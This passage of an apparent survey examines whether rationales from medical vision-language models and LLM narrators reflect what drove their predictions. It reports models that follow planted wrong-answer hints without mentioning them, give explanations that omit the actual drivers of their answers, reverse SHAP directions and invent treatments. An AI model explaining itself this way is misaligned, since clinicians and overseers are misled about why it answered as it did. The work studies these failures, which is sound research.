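A vision-language model such as LLaVA-Med or MedGemma can produce both the diagnosis and the rationale. *MMedExpert-R1* (2026) describes the design that medical models of this kind have largely kept since 2023. An image encoder extracts features, a small connecting layer converts them into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the output.

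The developer can ask for the answer directly or for reasoning text first. Reasoning first splits the process into two steps:

p(reasoning, answer | image, question) = p(reasoning | image, question) × p(answer | image, question, reasoning)

The same network now writes the text and makes the prediction, and it writes the text first, so the text can influence the prediction. Much depends on how the model learned to reason, though this seems a clear improvement on predicting first and explaining afterward.

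According to *Med3D-R1* (2026), two earlier medical models, MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1, learned without worked examples of reasoning. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to each question, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. The usual rewards are for the correct format and the correct answer. Suppose two of four responses are correct and earn 1 point each, while the other two earn 0. The average is 0.5, so both correct responses score half a point above it, even if one cited a real opacity and the other invented one.

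Newer training methods also check the reasoning. *Med3D-R1* adds a reward for consistency with the radiologist's report. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards correct bounding boxes and correct findings together, because without the joint check its model tended to write identical findings for different regions. *OpenMedReason* (2026) provides 196,000 training examples with reasoning based on biomedical publications. This work should make the text more medically correct, but does not by itself make it a better account of the model, since the standard is again what a human expert wrote.

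Reasoning can also make the answers worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, tested seven models on five sets of questions about medical images:

| Model | Average accuracy, direct answer | Average accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Lingshu 7B | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| Hulu-Med 7B | 76.4% | 62.1% |
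| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% |

Most of these models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set.

Wu and colleagues think the problem starts when the model describes the image in words. If it describes a faint opacity as normal lung, each later sentence builds on that description, and the model relies less and less on the image. To test this, they gave the models a box around the relevant region and a good written description of the image. On one question set, this help raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy with reasoning from 66.2% to 84.5%, about the same as when it answered directly with the same help. This supports their explanation, although a good description may sometimes contain the answer. For a clinician reading such a rationale,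 the opening description of the image is probably the part most worth checking, since the rest can follow logically from a misreading.

### Why the order proves little

Designs that generate the explanation before the prediction are called explain-then-predict, a term that Kayser and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Oana-Maria Camburu and co-workers. In the strict version, as Blasko defines it, the predictor receives only the explanation, so any evidence it uses from the input must appear in that text.

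An ordinary vision-language model, by contrast, still has the image when it produces the answer, as the second factor in the formula shows. It could write about the right lower lobe and then answer "pneumonia" because of the word PORTABLE in the corner of the film. Showing that the answer depends on the text requires an experiment, such as changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

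Blasko's own X-ray model comes closer to the strict version. It writes an explanation for each of seven diagnoses, and a "critic" network scores how well each explanation matches the image. The model uses those scores as its predictions, and Blasko calls its explanations faithful by design. Its average AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.747 for a leading classifier that gives no explanations.

That goes too far, because the critic receives the whole image and a text that names the diagnosis. It could learn to look for pneumonia whenever the text mentions pneumonia and ignore the rest of the sentence. Blasko showed that an early version of the critic could barely tell matching from mismatched pairs when the blind model had written the sentences (AUROC 0.55, against 0.85 for the full model's sentences), so that version did use the content of the explanation. But Blasko then trained it further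 on the diagnoses themselves, which could have taught it the shortcut.

Sometimes the answer does depend on the rationale, but mostly on its last sentence. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict death in hospital from the intensive-care records of 3,228 patients. With one model, gpt-oss-120b, 71.7% of rationales ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer then largely repeated. The model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient, so its scores no longer separated borderline cases from clear ones. The rationales also tended to list evidence for only one outcome.

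Jang and colleagues therefore trained a model to write a case for survival and a case for death, and then to give the outcome with no verdict in between. The risk comes from the model's raw scores ℓ for the two possible answers:

risk = exp(ℓ_death) / [exp(ℓ_death) + exp(ℓ_survival)]

For one patient who died, the model's rationale listed very high early potassium and raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, as evidence for death, and the later fall in potassium as evidence for survival. Across five datasets, the average gap between predicted risks and actual outcomes was 0.038, compared with 0.219 for the strongest earlier method based on language models.

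To make the training examples, the researchers prompted a stronger language model to assume each outcome in turn and list only the evidence for it, or to write nothing if there was none. The procedure gives the clinician a more balanced rationale. It also shows how readily a language model can use the same record to support whichever outcome it is given.

### A separate language model as narrator

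Many hospital risk models produce only a number. A developer can leave such a model unchanged and have a language model write the explanation afterwards. Only the risk model needs training on patient outcomes, and an off-the-shelf language model can do the writing.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system of this kind for suspected appendicitis in children. The clinician types a description of the child, and a language model extracts the values that the risk model needs. A program discards implausible values, and then XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, computes the risk. The language model then uses the risk score and the extracted values to write a report for the clinician.

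The narrator in such a system receives the patient's data x and the prediction f(x), but no information about how f works. Suppose two hospitals have different mortality models, and both give the intensive-care patient from the earlier example a risk of 34%. The first model relies mainly on her lactate and the second mainly on her age. The narrator receives the same record and the same number in both hospitals, so it has no basis for writing different rationales. A rationale that gives lactate as the main reason would be correct for only the first model. A more capable language model would have more medical knowledge, but it would still lack information about how f works unless the developer gave it something like the SHAP values.

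The text is therefore a medical guess at the reasons. The guess may be good if the risk model relies on the same things as doctors, but risk models also learn from how hospitals work. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) uses kidney-injury data in which each laboratory value is classed as low, normal, high or unknown, partly because doctors' choice of tests is informative. A model trained on such data might lower a patient's predicted risk because nobody measured her lactate, which a narrator is unlikely to guess.

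Dasula and colleagues also compared the features that a small language model and XGBoost relied on for 300 hospital admissions. The language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, named the five most important of 50 features, and the researchers compared these with the five that SHAP values ranked highest for XGBoost. On average, the two lists shared little more than one feature. The top feature matched in 2.3% of cases, about as often as a random pick from the 50 would.

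This is only indirect evidence about narrators, because the language model was explaining its own predictions, which were no better than chance. A stronger model that was given XGBoost's prediction would probably do better. But *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. In its tests on financial data, language models' stated reasons seemed to reflect the names of the features more than the patterns in the dataset. This would affect narrators too, since they are given the feature names and the data of only one patient.

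### What clinical reports teach a model to write

Radiologists' hedging affects the classifier as well as the wording of the rationale. In MIMIC-NLE, CheXbert decides from the report's wording whether a finding is "uncertain". The classifier trained on those labels therefore learns to predict when a radiologist would hedge, which is different from estimating the probability of disease. A radiologist may hedge because the film is poor, because she knows little about the patient, or out of habit.

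The confidence score a language model gives when asked doesn't necessarily reflect its accuracy. In the kidney-injury study by Dasula and colleagues, the model's average stated confidence was 0.86 when its accuracy was 49%. With a different prompt format, its average confidence was 0.94 whether its accuracy was 68% or 75%.

Radiologists also routinely compare a scan with earlier ones, and models copy this even when they have no earlier scan. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained MedGemma-4B to write reports from single X-rays. The model referred to earlier scans or changes over time in 22.9% of its findings sections and 43.8% of its concluding summaries. For a version trained with earlier scans and other clinical context, where these existed, the rates were 10.7% and 25.8% when it was tested without them.

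These figures come from counting keywords such as "stable" and "increased", which don't always refer to a prior exam. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) checked a similar keyword count against radiologists' own counts. The keyword method found 0.76 references per generated report and the radiologists found 0.63, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower but still high.

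Removing comparisons from the training text works well. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) cut the false references by 99.8% this way, but a score for clinical accuracy fell by 4%. The MIMIC-NLE filters also remove sentences with words such as "prior" and "change", but they miss some comparisons. Rio-Torto and colleagues quote sentences from the dataset that begin "There is again" and "New opacification". A decoder that learns to write "new" can mislead a doctor badly, because a new opacity suggests acute illness while an old one may be a scar.

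Models also add findings that are typical of a diagnosis but that the patient doesn't have. A decoder explaining pneumonia tends to mention an opacity because the training sentences usually do. Narrators can make similar errors with patient records. In some runs of *NEURON* (2026), a small language model wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, drugs that support the circulation, when the patient was receiving neither. A larger model was more reliable.

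Such inventions seem much rarer when the model works from text than when it interprets an image. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model reorganised existing reports into a standard format. Trainee doctors found unsupported content in 1.0% of 513 X-ray reports and 1.5% of 407 CT reports. Jang and colleagues similarly found that only 1.3% of their model's rationales cited a feature or value not in the record.

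A rationale with accurate facts can still give poor reasons. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist reviewed a handful of a model's risk explanations. Some closely matched the specialist's judgement, but others sounded plausible while overemphasising weak or irrelevant signals. A narrator could quote every laboratory value correctly and still name the wrong one as the reason for the 34%.

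## Checking whether the rationale reflects the prediction

A clinician who reads that raised lactate and low blood pressure explain a 34% risk of death can check both values in the record, but not whether either of them produced the 34%. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that they, too, have no separate way to see a model's real reasoning and compare the text with it. Researchers therefore experiment on the model, as they do with importance maps, but the tests work differently because a sentence has no scores for ranking features and deleting them.

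Some tests change the input, for example by adding a hint or removing a laboratory value, and check whether the rationale mentions the change when it alters the answer. Others keep the image and question fixed, edit the model's written reasoning, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Editing the reasoning makes sense only for models that write it before they answer. If a decoder or a separate narrator writes the rationale after the prediction, editing it cannot change the prediction, so only the input tests apply.

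### Three papers from 2023

In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-workers gave language models prompts whose worked examples biased them toward a particular answer. The models' responses shifted toward that answer, but their written reasoning gave other explanations and did not mention the bias in the examples.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search for such cases. They trained a network to insert words that change a model's prediction, then checked whether the new explanation contained those words. In one example, a model had to judge whether a description of a man in a black suit supports the statement "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the model's answer to "contradiction", but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person. On one set of common-sense questions, they found insertions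 that changed the prediction but were missing from the explanation for up to 59% of the items. They warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the search covers only one kind of failure and depends on how well the inserting network works.

Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning text by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with rows of dots. The reasoning changed the model's answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra word problems, but in under 10% on school science questions. The same model can therefore depend on its reasoning text for one task and hardly use it for another, so results from algebra don't show whether a model relies on its reasoning text for chest X-rays.

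### Comparing what moved the answer with what the text mentions

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) extended the input test to medicine and made it more precise. Its method breaks a question about a patient into concepts, such as her vital signs or her refusal of treatment, and estimates two numbers for each concept.

The first is the concept's causal effect. A second language model rewrites the question without the concept and keeps everything else the same. The tested model then answers both versions many times. The effect measures how far its spread of answers y moves:

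effect = Σ_y p_new(y) · ln[ p_new(y) / p_old(y) ]

If the concept makes no difference, the effect is 0. If the model splits its answers 90–10 between two options with the concept and 60–40 without it, the effect is 0.31.

The second number is how often the model's explanations say or imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. A score near 1 means the explanations most often mention the concepts that most affect the answer, and a score near 0 means how often a concept is mentioned is unrelated to its effect. Because each question has only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model to pool information across questions.

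The test covered 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, with 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude). Newer models have since replaced all three.

One question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure. In hospital she is alert and oriented, denies being underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are three of the concepts, with Claude's results:

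| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor reading those explanations would reasonably conclude that the refusal and the vital signs determined the prediction, and would not learn that "alert and oriented" influenced it more.

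Matton and colleagues note that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If two findings support the same diagnosis, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both look unimportant. The deletion test for heatmaps has the same problem when a patient has pneumonia in both lungs.

This weakness is worse in a simpler version of the test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six language models answer 150 MedQA questions and list the key concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of deletions changed the answer. The figure was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

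There are more ordinary explanations. A correct diagnosis usually rests on several findings and should survive the loss of one, as a doctor's would. An unsure model may also change its answer when asked again, regardless of what the researchers delete. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent of the six models, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs, and the score does not subtract changes that would have happened anyway. The 23.3% probably understates how many of the cited concepts mattered, though it's hard to say by how much.

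*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower figure, about 10%, for ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each reasoning step had to quote a passage from the question, and the researchers blanked out that passage in the question but left the reasoning step in place. This is therefore another deletion test on the input, although the paper presents it as a test of reasoning steps, and it has the same problem with overlapping evidence.

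### Predicting the answer for a similar patient

A rationale that names the true reasons should also help a reader guess what the model will do next. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Other language models played the reader. They saw one patient with the model's answer, and then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without the reasoning text and once with it. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is:

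gain = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

A reader who is right 70% of the time without the text and 85% with it has a gain of 50%, because the text removed half of the errors.

For one dataset of diabetes records, the written reasoning of Olmo3-7B accurately gave glucose as the deciding factor. The model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and the gain was 76.7%. The researchers then trained the model to keep its reasoning to a set length. The reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but the model now answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, and the gain fell to 11.8%.

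Most of that loss came from the model becoming erratic, and no explanation can make an erratic model predictable. The rationales looked much the same before and after, which should worry a hospital. A doctor reading them one patient at a time would have had little chance of noticing that glucose no longer determined the model's answer.

### Hints that the text does not mention

In the hint test, researchers add a cue that should not determine the answer and check whether it does. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions, naming a wrong option. The three models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. When it was added, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned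 it in 51% of cases.

A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a hint as an instruction, so the high rates are less worrying than they look. Leaving the hint out of the rationale is a more serious problem. In a hospital, the hint might be a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter, and a radiologist would want to know if the model's "second opinion" had only repeated the letter.

A hint to a vision-language model can be in the prompt or in the picture. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) used both in *Beyond What They Say*, though not on medical images. They took 50 pictures of coloured polygons that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had described correctly. They drew marks on each picture indicating a wrong colour, then added a written hint indicating the same colour.

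| Misleading hints | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Someone who counted only the silent errors would think the second condition was much safer, even though the model was wrong slightly more often. Of the 49 wrong answers in the second condition, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the written hint, and just 8 came with explanations that mentioned the marks at all. Similarly, a radiology model's explanation might report the influence of the referral letter but omit the influence of a ring that someone had drawn on the film.

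Telling the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any hints made it disclose them more often but did not reduce its errors. On 40 of the polygon pictures, this instruction cut silent errors from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong colour 39 times. Newer commercial models varied a good deal. A GPT-6 model followed the hints in 19 of 22 visual puzzles and never mentioned them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon pictures and mentioned them every time.

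Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) tested 18 models on mathematics and science problems with pictures. Models trained to reason at length referred to misleading hints more often than other models did, but their long, fluent text could also read like a careful description of the image when the answer had come from the hint.

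These tests can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. A model that has learned to rely on the word PORTABLE in the corner of an X-ray film will pass them all unless someone tests it with and without that word.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also cut off the reasoning text after each step and asked the models for an answer. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and what they wrote afterwards tended to reinforce it. On the mathematics problems, later steps improved the accuracy of models trained to reason but made little difference to that of other models.

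Cutting text off shows when a model settles on an answer, but not whether a particular clinical statement matters to it. For that, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, developed a test called CoT-Mediate. They applied it to LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B using VQA-RAD, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images. An invented question about an X-ray with fluid around one lung, "Is the fluid on the right side?", shows the steps:

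1. The model looks at the X-ray, writes "There is fluid at the base of the right lung", and answers yes.
2. A second language model changes exactly one clinical detail, here "right" to "left". It also records the answer that the edited text implies, which is now no.
3. The researchers give the tested model the same X-ray and question with the edited text, and it answers again.
4. If the new answer is no, the model followed the edit. If it is still yes, the model ignored it.

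An edit is eligible only if its implied answer differs from the one the model gives when it receives its own unedited text in the same way. The Mediation Faithfulness Score is the share of eligible edits that the model followed:

MFS = (edits where the new answer matches the implied answer) / (eligible edits)

In one condition, for example, LLaVA-Med followed 5 of the 29 eligible edits that swapped left and right, for a score of 17.2%.

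The researchers gave the model each edited text in two ways. In the first, they presented it as outside evidence, under the heading "Evidence:", and told the model to base its answer only on that. In the second, which is closer to ordinary use, they put the text where the model's own reasoning belongs, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there with an answer.

| Type of edit | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as own words | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as own words |
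|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Finding present or absent | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

LLaVA-Med's predictions appear mostly independent of its reasoning under the first method, but the second method gives the opposite result. The choice of method matters much less for MedGemma.

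Bhowal and colleagues give the gap between the two methods for LLaVA-Med as 39.8 points, although 73.5 minus 33.3 is 40.2. The figures differ because the gap counts only edits that were eligible under both methods. The model sometimes gives a different answer to its unedited text depending on how it receives that text, so an edit can be eligible under one method and not the other. The evidence percentage is based on 463 eligible edits and the own-words percentage on 479, but only 460 edits were eligible under both. Of these, the model followed 190 only when they were presented as its own words and 7 only when they were presented as evidence, and (190 − 7)/460 is 39.8%. The same calculation for MedGemma gives 4.9 points, while subtracting the percentages gives 5.7.

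### Rewording and deference

On a yes/no question, a model that changes its answer can only switch to the one the edited reasoning implies. A model that answered at random would therefore score about 50%, not far below MedGemma's 61.6%. The test needs a control to rule out random answering, and Bhowal and colleagues have a good one. They reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical fact and delivered it in the same two ways. This changed between 0.5% and 3.3% of answers, so the models were reacting to the clinical edit, not just to new wording.

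A second problem with the evidence method is that a model may follow the text only because of an instruction in the prompt. When the researchers removed the instruction to rely on the evidence, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of its apparent responsiveness came from the instruction. For LLaVA-Med, removing the instruction made no clear difference.

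They also kept the text identical and changed only its label. MedGemma followed the text slightly more often when it was labelled "A senior radiologist's note" than "A medical student's note" (46.1% against 42.5%). LLaVA-Med treated these two labels alike but followed the text much less often when the label was "Your own earlier finding" (16.0%). It followed 73.5% of the edits when the same text replaced its own reasoning, so labelling text as the model's own evidently has much less effect than putting it where the model's reasoning would be.

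The left/right result has the most obvious clinical consequences, because confusing the two can lead to surgery on the wrong side. The exact percentages are uncertain, since they are based on only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, and no radiologist checked the implied answers. Still, these edits scored well below the average in both models under both methods. If one of these models writes "left lower lobe", the word "left" may have had little to do with its answer.

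### What a followed edit proves

If the answer changes to match an edited rationale, this shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the original rationale was complete. Suppose a model detects the word PORTABLE on a film, writes "opacity in the right lower lobe" because such films usually come with such sentences, and then answers "pneumonia" based on that sentence. Changing the sentence would change the answer, so the model would pass the test even though its rationale omits the word PORTABLE.

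The text may also drive the answer simply by stating it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues checked for this with 50 recoloured photographs and misleading hints. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 3 right with its own misled reasoning in place, and 30 when they replaced this with reasoning it had written for the same photograph without hints. It got 38 right when they supplied only the answer from that reasoning, and 1 when they supplied the reasoning without its answer. This shows that replacing a rationale can change the answer even when the reasoning itself has little effect. It doesn't show that good visual reasoning is useless, because the text left after they removed the answer was mostly generic.

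Something similar probably inflates the CoT-Mediate scores. If the question is whether there is fluid around the lung, changing "there is fluid" to "there is no fluid" nearly gives the answer. Edits that switch a finding between present and absent make up 285 of LLaVA-Med's 479 edits under the own-words method. Without such edits, LLaVA-Med's score drops from 73.5% to about 55%, and MedGemma's drops from 61.6% to about 52%.

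An answer that doesn't change after the edit is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the image to correctly reject a false statement. Bhowal and colleagues tested this by replacing the image with a plain grey one and presenting the edited text as evidence. The share of MedGemma's answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%, so the image had apparently prevented the edited text from changing about one answer in eight. Clinicians would want a model to use the image this way, but it counts against the model in the score.

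For LLaVA-Med, the share rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%. Bhowal and colleagues think this means the model's answers retain more visual information. But about 61% of its answers stayed the same when there was no visual information, so most of the answers that didn't change after the edit can't have depended on the image. They seem more likely to have depended on the wording of the question or a tendency to answer yes.

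Testing whether the text itself describes the image requires another experiment. *CheXthought* (2026) hid regions of chest X-rays and checked which findings the models still reported. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, stopped reporting an enlarged heart every time but still reported fluid around the lung in 75% of cases.

A rationale that fits the answer doesn't show that the model read the image properly. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to assign mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The models' answers and rationales usually pointed to the same category, but on one dataset both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The models' stated confidence didn't fall when the researchers replaced the mammogram with a blank image or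 an unrelated photograph.

In one exam, the correct category was 0, which means the patient needs more imaging. InternVL3 answered 0 and was marked correct, although its rationale described a normal breast, which would be category 1. MedGemma also described a normal breast, answered 1, and was marked wrong.

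## Linking the text to the map

Decoders and narrators usually generate text without using an importance map, so the text and the map can contradict each other. Developers can link them by computing the map first and having a language model turn it into text, or by training a vision-language model to mark a region of the image and then reason about it. The first method can guarantee that the text matches the map, at least when ordinary code copies the map's contents into the text. The second guarantees that the text comes with a marked region, but the text may still not match that region.

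### From SHAP values to a narrative

*NEURON* predicts whether patients with acute heart failure in intensive care will die in hospital. Its risk models use 18 features, such as urine output and oxygen saturation, along with numbers derived from the medical codes in the patient's record. The system explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Software computes the SHAP values, ranks the features by size, and uses each value's sign to record whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk.
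2. The software merges 32 of the numbers derived from the medical codes into a single driver, because none of them means anything to a clinician on its own.
3. Fixed Python code writes out the drivers and the patient's measurements. It gives each measurement's value and effect, and notes whether it crosses a published threshold, such as 43 mg/dL for blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a marker of kidney function.
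4. A search retrieves related terms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and passages from the patient's notes. A hand-built knowledge base adds a short interpretation of each feature.
5. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, receives all of this and writes a section on each kind of evidence, followed by an "integrated interpretation".

Fixed code is useful in the third step because language models can contradict SHAP values in the prompt. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a language model received feature scores for one loan application and wrote a fluent explanation of the borrower's high risk. The explanation contained four statements that a reader could check against the scores, and three of them reversed the direction.

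*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern across several non-clinical datasets. The language models each copied at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but they also made plausible statements that contradicted the SHAP values. In one credit dataset, GPT-4o mini named the applicant's checking account as the top reason regardless of its actual rank. In a student dataset, the three strongest features sometimes all pointed towards passing despite an unfavourable prediction, and two language models then justified the prediction by presenting favourable features as risks.

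The same could happen with a patient whose predicted risk of death is 34% in a unit where the average is 45%. Her SHAP values would add up to −0.11, but a language model asked to explain her "high" risk might still say that the features that lowered her predicted risk had raised it.

### What the coverage scores measure

*NEURON* includes two checks of the text against the SHAP values. SHAP-mass coverage is the share of the total credit that belongs to features the text mentions:

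coverage = Σ |φ| for the top features mentioned / Σ |φ| for all the top features

The completeness score is stricter. It is the share of required features for which the text gives the right name, value and direction.

The septic-shock rationale from the earlier intensive-care example mentions lactate, blood pressure and age. Their absolute SHAP values add up to 0.23, out of 0.28 for all five features, so the rationale's coverage is 0.82. Its completeness is 0 because it gives no values. Coverage would stay at 0.82 even if the rationale described the raised lactate as lowering the risk.

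*NEURON*'s narratives averaged 0.942 for coverage and 0.718 for completeness. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a language model that explained intensive-care predictions without SHAP values scored 0.171 on a related measure.

The coverage figure leaves out the 32 numbers merged into one driver in step 2. Adding them raised the AUROC of one risk model, XGBoost, from 0.73 to 0.75, so the model evidently uses them. If they received a quarter of a patient's total credit, a text with 0.942 coverage of the rest would account for only about 71% of the total.

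The averages also come from 30 runs on the same data, apparently from a single stay in intensive care, so they show how much one patient's explanation varies. Other patients' explanations could score quite differently. The researchers scored each narrative against SHAP values slightly different from those given to the language model, which may have lowered both scores a little.

### Better writing from the same evidence

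The researchers also had a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, judge the narratives against a plain-text version of the SHAP values:

| Judge's score (0 to 1) | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narratives scored higher for readability and perceived usefulness, but almost the same for faithfulness. The faithfulness score measures only whether the text matches the evidence in the prompt, because the judge never ran the mortality model. Oddly, text that just restates SHAP values scored no higher than 0.753, which suggests the judge isn't very precise. The evaluation also included no clinicians.

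A good report is weak evidence that the language model used the map. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive-care admissions. With their best prompt, the reports averaged 88.6 out of 100 when GPT-4o had only the patient's data, and 89.8 when it also had the predicted risk and SHAP values. With a simpler prompt, the gain was larger, from 72.3 to 77.6. Another language model scored the reports, although its scores had closely matched clinicians' on an earlier set.

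The text can also be less stable than it looks. *NEURON*'s researchers changed the patient's data slightly, recomputed the SHAP values, and compared the new list of top features with the original:

overlap = features on both lists / features on either list

The lists of the top five features had an average overlap of 0.748, so small changes in the data often altered the list. For comparison, two lists that share four of their five features have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. The narratives scored a perfect 1.000 for consistency in which features they mentioned, but only because the language model received the same SHAP values every time. In a hospital, a repeat blood test could change the top features, and the narrative would then contain different reasons but read just as fluently.

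Fixed code, retrieved evidence and explicit rules also failed to stop the language model from adding information that none of its inputs supported.

### Separating the model's reasons from medical knowledge

*NEURON* prompts the language model not to mention SHAP, attribution, coefficients or "internal mechanics". This probably makes the text easier to read, but it also hides where each reason came from.

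In one sample interpretation, raised BUN and low urine output suggest that the heart and kidneys are failing together, low oxygen is probably due to fluid in the lungs, and acute respiratory failure "further complicates the clinical picture". BUN, urine output and oxygen saturation are inputs to the risk model, while fluid in the lungs is the language model's medical interpretation. Acute respiratory failure is not one of the 18 features and may have come from the medical codes, which affect the prediction, or from the notes, which don't.

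The evidence sections above the interpretation have labels, including one for the model's drivers, so a careful reader could trace some of this. But a busy clinician is more likely to read only the final paragraph. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a similar design, in which a language model combines SHAP values and background information into a single narrative.

A report can instead keep the sources apart all the way through. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, which classifies heartbeats, uses separate parts for the prediction, its key drivers, the interpretation and the cautions. For the earlier intensive-care patient, a layout of this kind might read:

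| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| SHAP values for this prediction | Starting from the average risk of 12%, lactate of 4.6 mmol/L added 10 points, age 78 added 7, blood pressure of 58 mmHg added 6 and creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL added 2. A heart rate of 84 subtracted 3. |
| General medical knowledge | Raised lactate with low blood pressure can be a sign of septic shock. The risk model has no input for septic shock. |

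Fixed code can write the entire first row. If the language model invents something, the mistake appears in the second row, where the clinician has no reason to treat it as part of the calculation. The layout shows which claims depend on the SHAP values, but it doesn't make those values more accurate.

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) takes labelling further, with a system that reaches its conclusions by applying explicit rules to facts about the patient. Its explanations record the rules and facts that led to each conclusion, along with their sources. They can describe the actual calculation only because the system works by rules, and a neural network leaves no comparable record.

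### Turning a heatmap into words

SHAP values for a patient record come with feature names, such as "lactate". A heatmap has only coloured pixels, so the software or the language model must identify what they show.

In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) did this for brain MRI. Their best classifier identified three types of tumour with 96% accuracy. For each scan, the system makes a heatmap with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and keeps only the hottest pixels. It lays the result over a standard brain atlas and counts how many highlighted pixels fall in each named region. A language model then writes a report from the predicted tumour type and a list of regions with percentages.

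The conversion loses information at several points:

- The cut-off keeps a fixed share of the pixels, between 3% and 30%, even if the heatmap is almost flat. The language model therefore receives a definite region however weak the evidence was.
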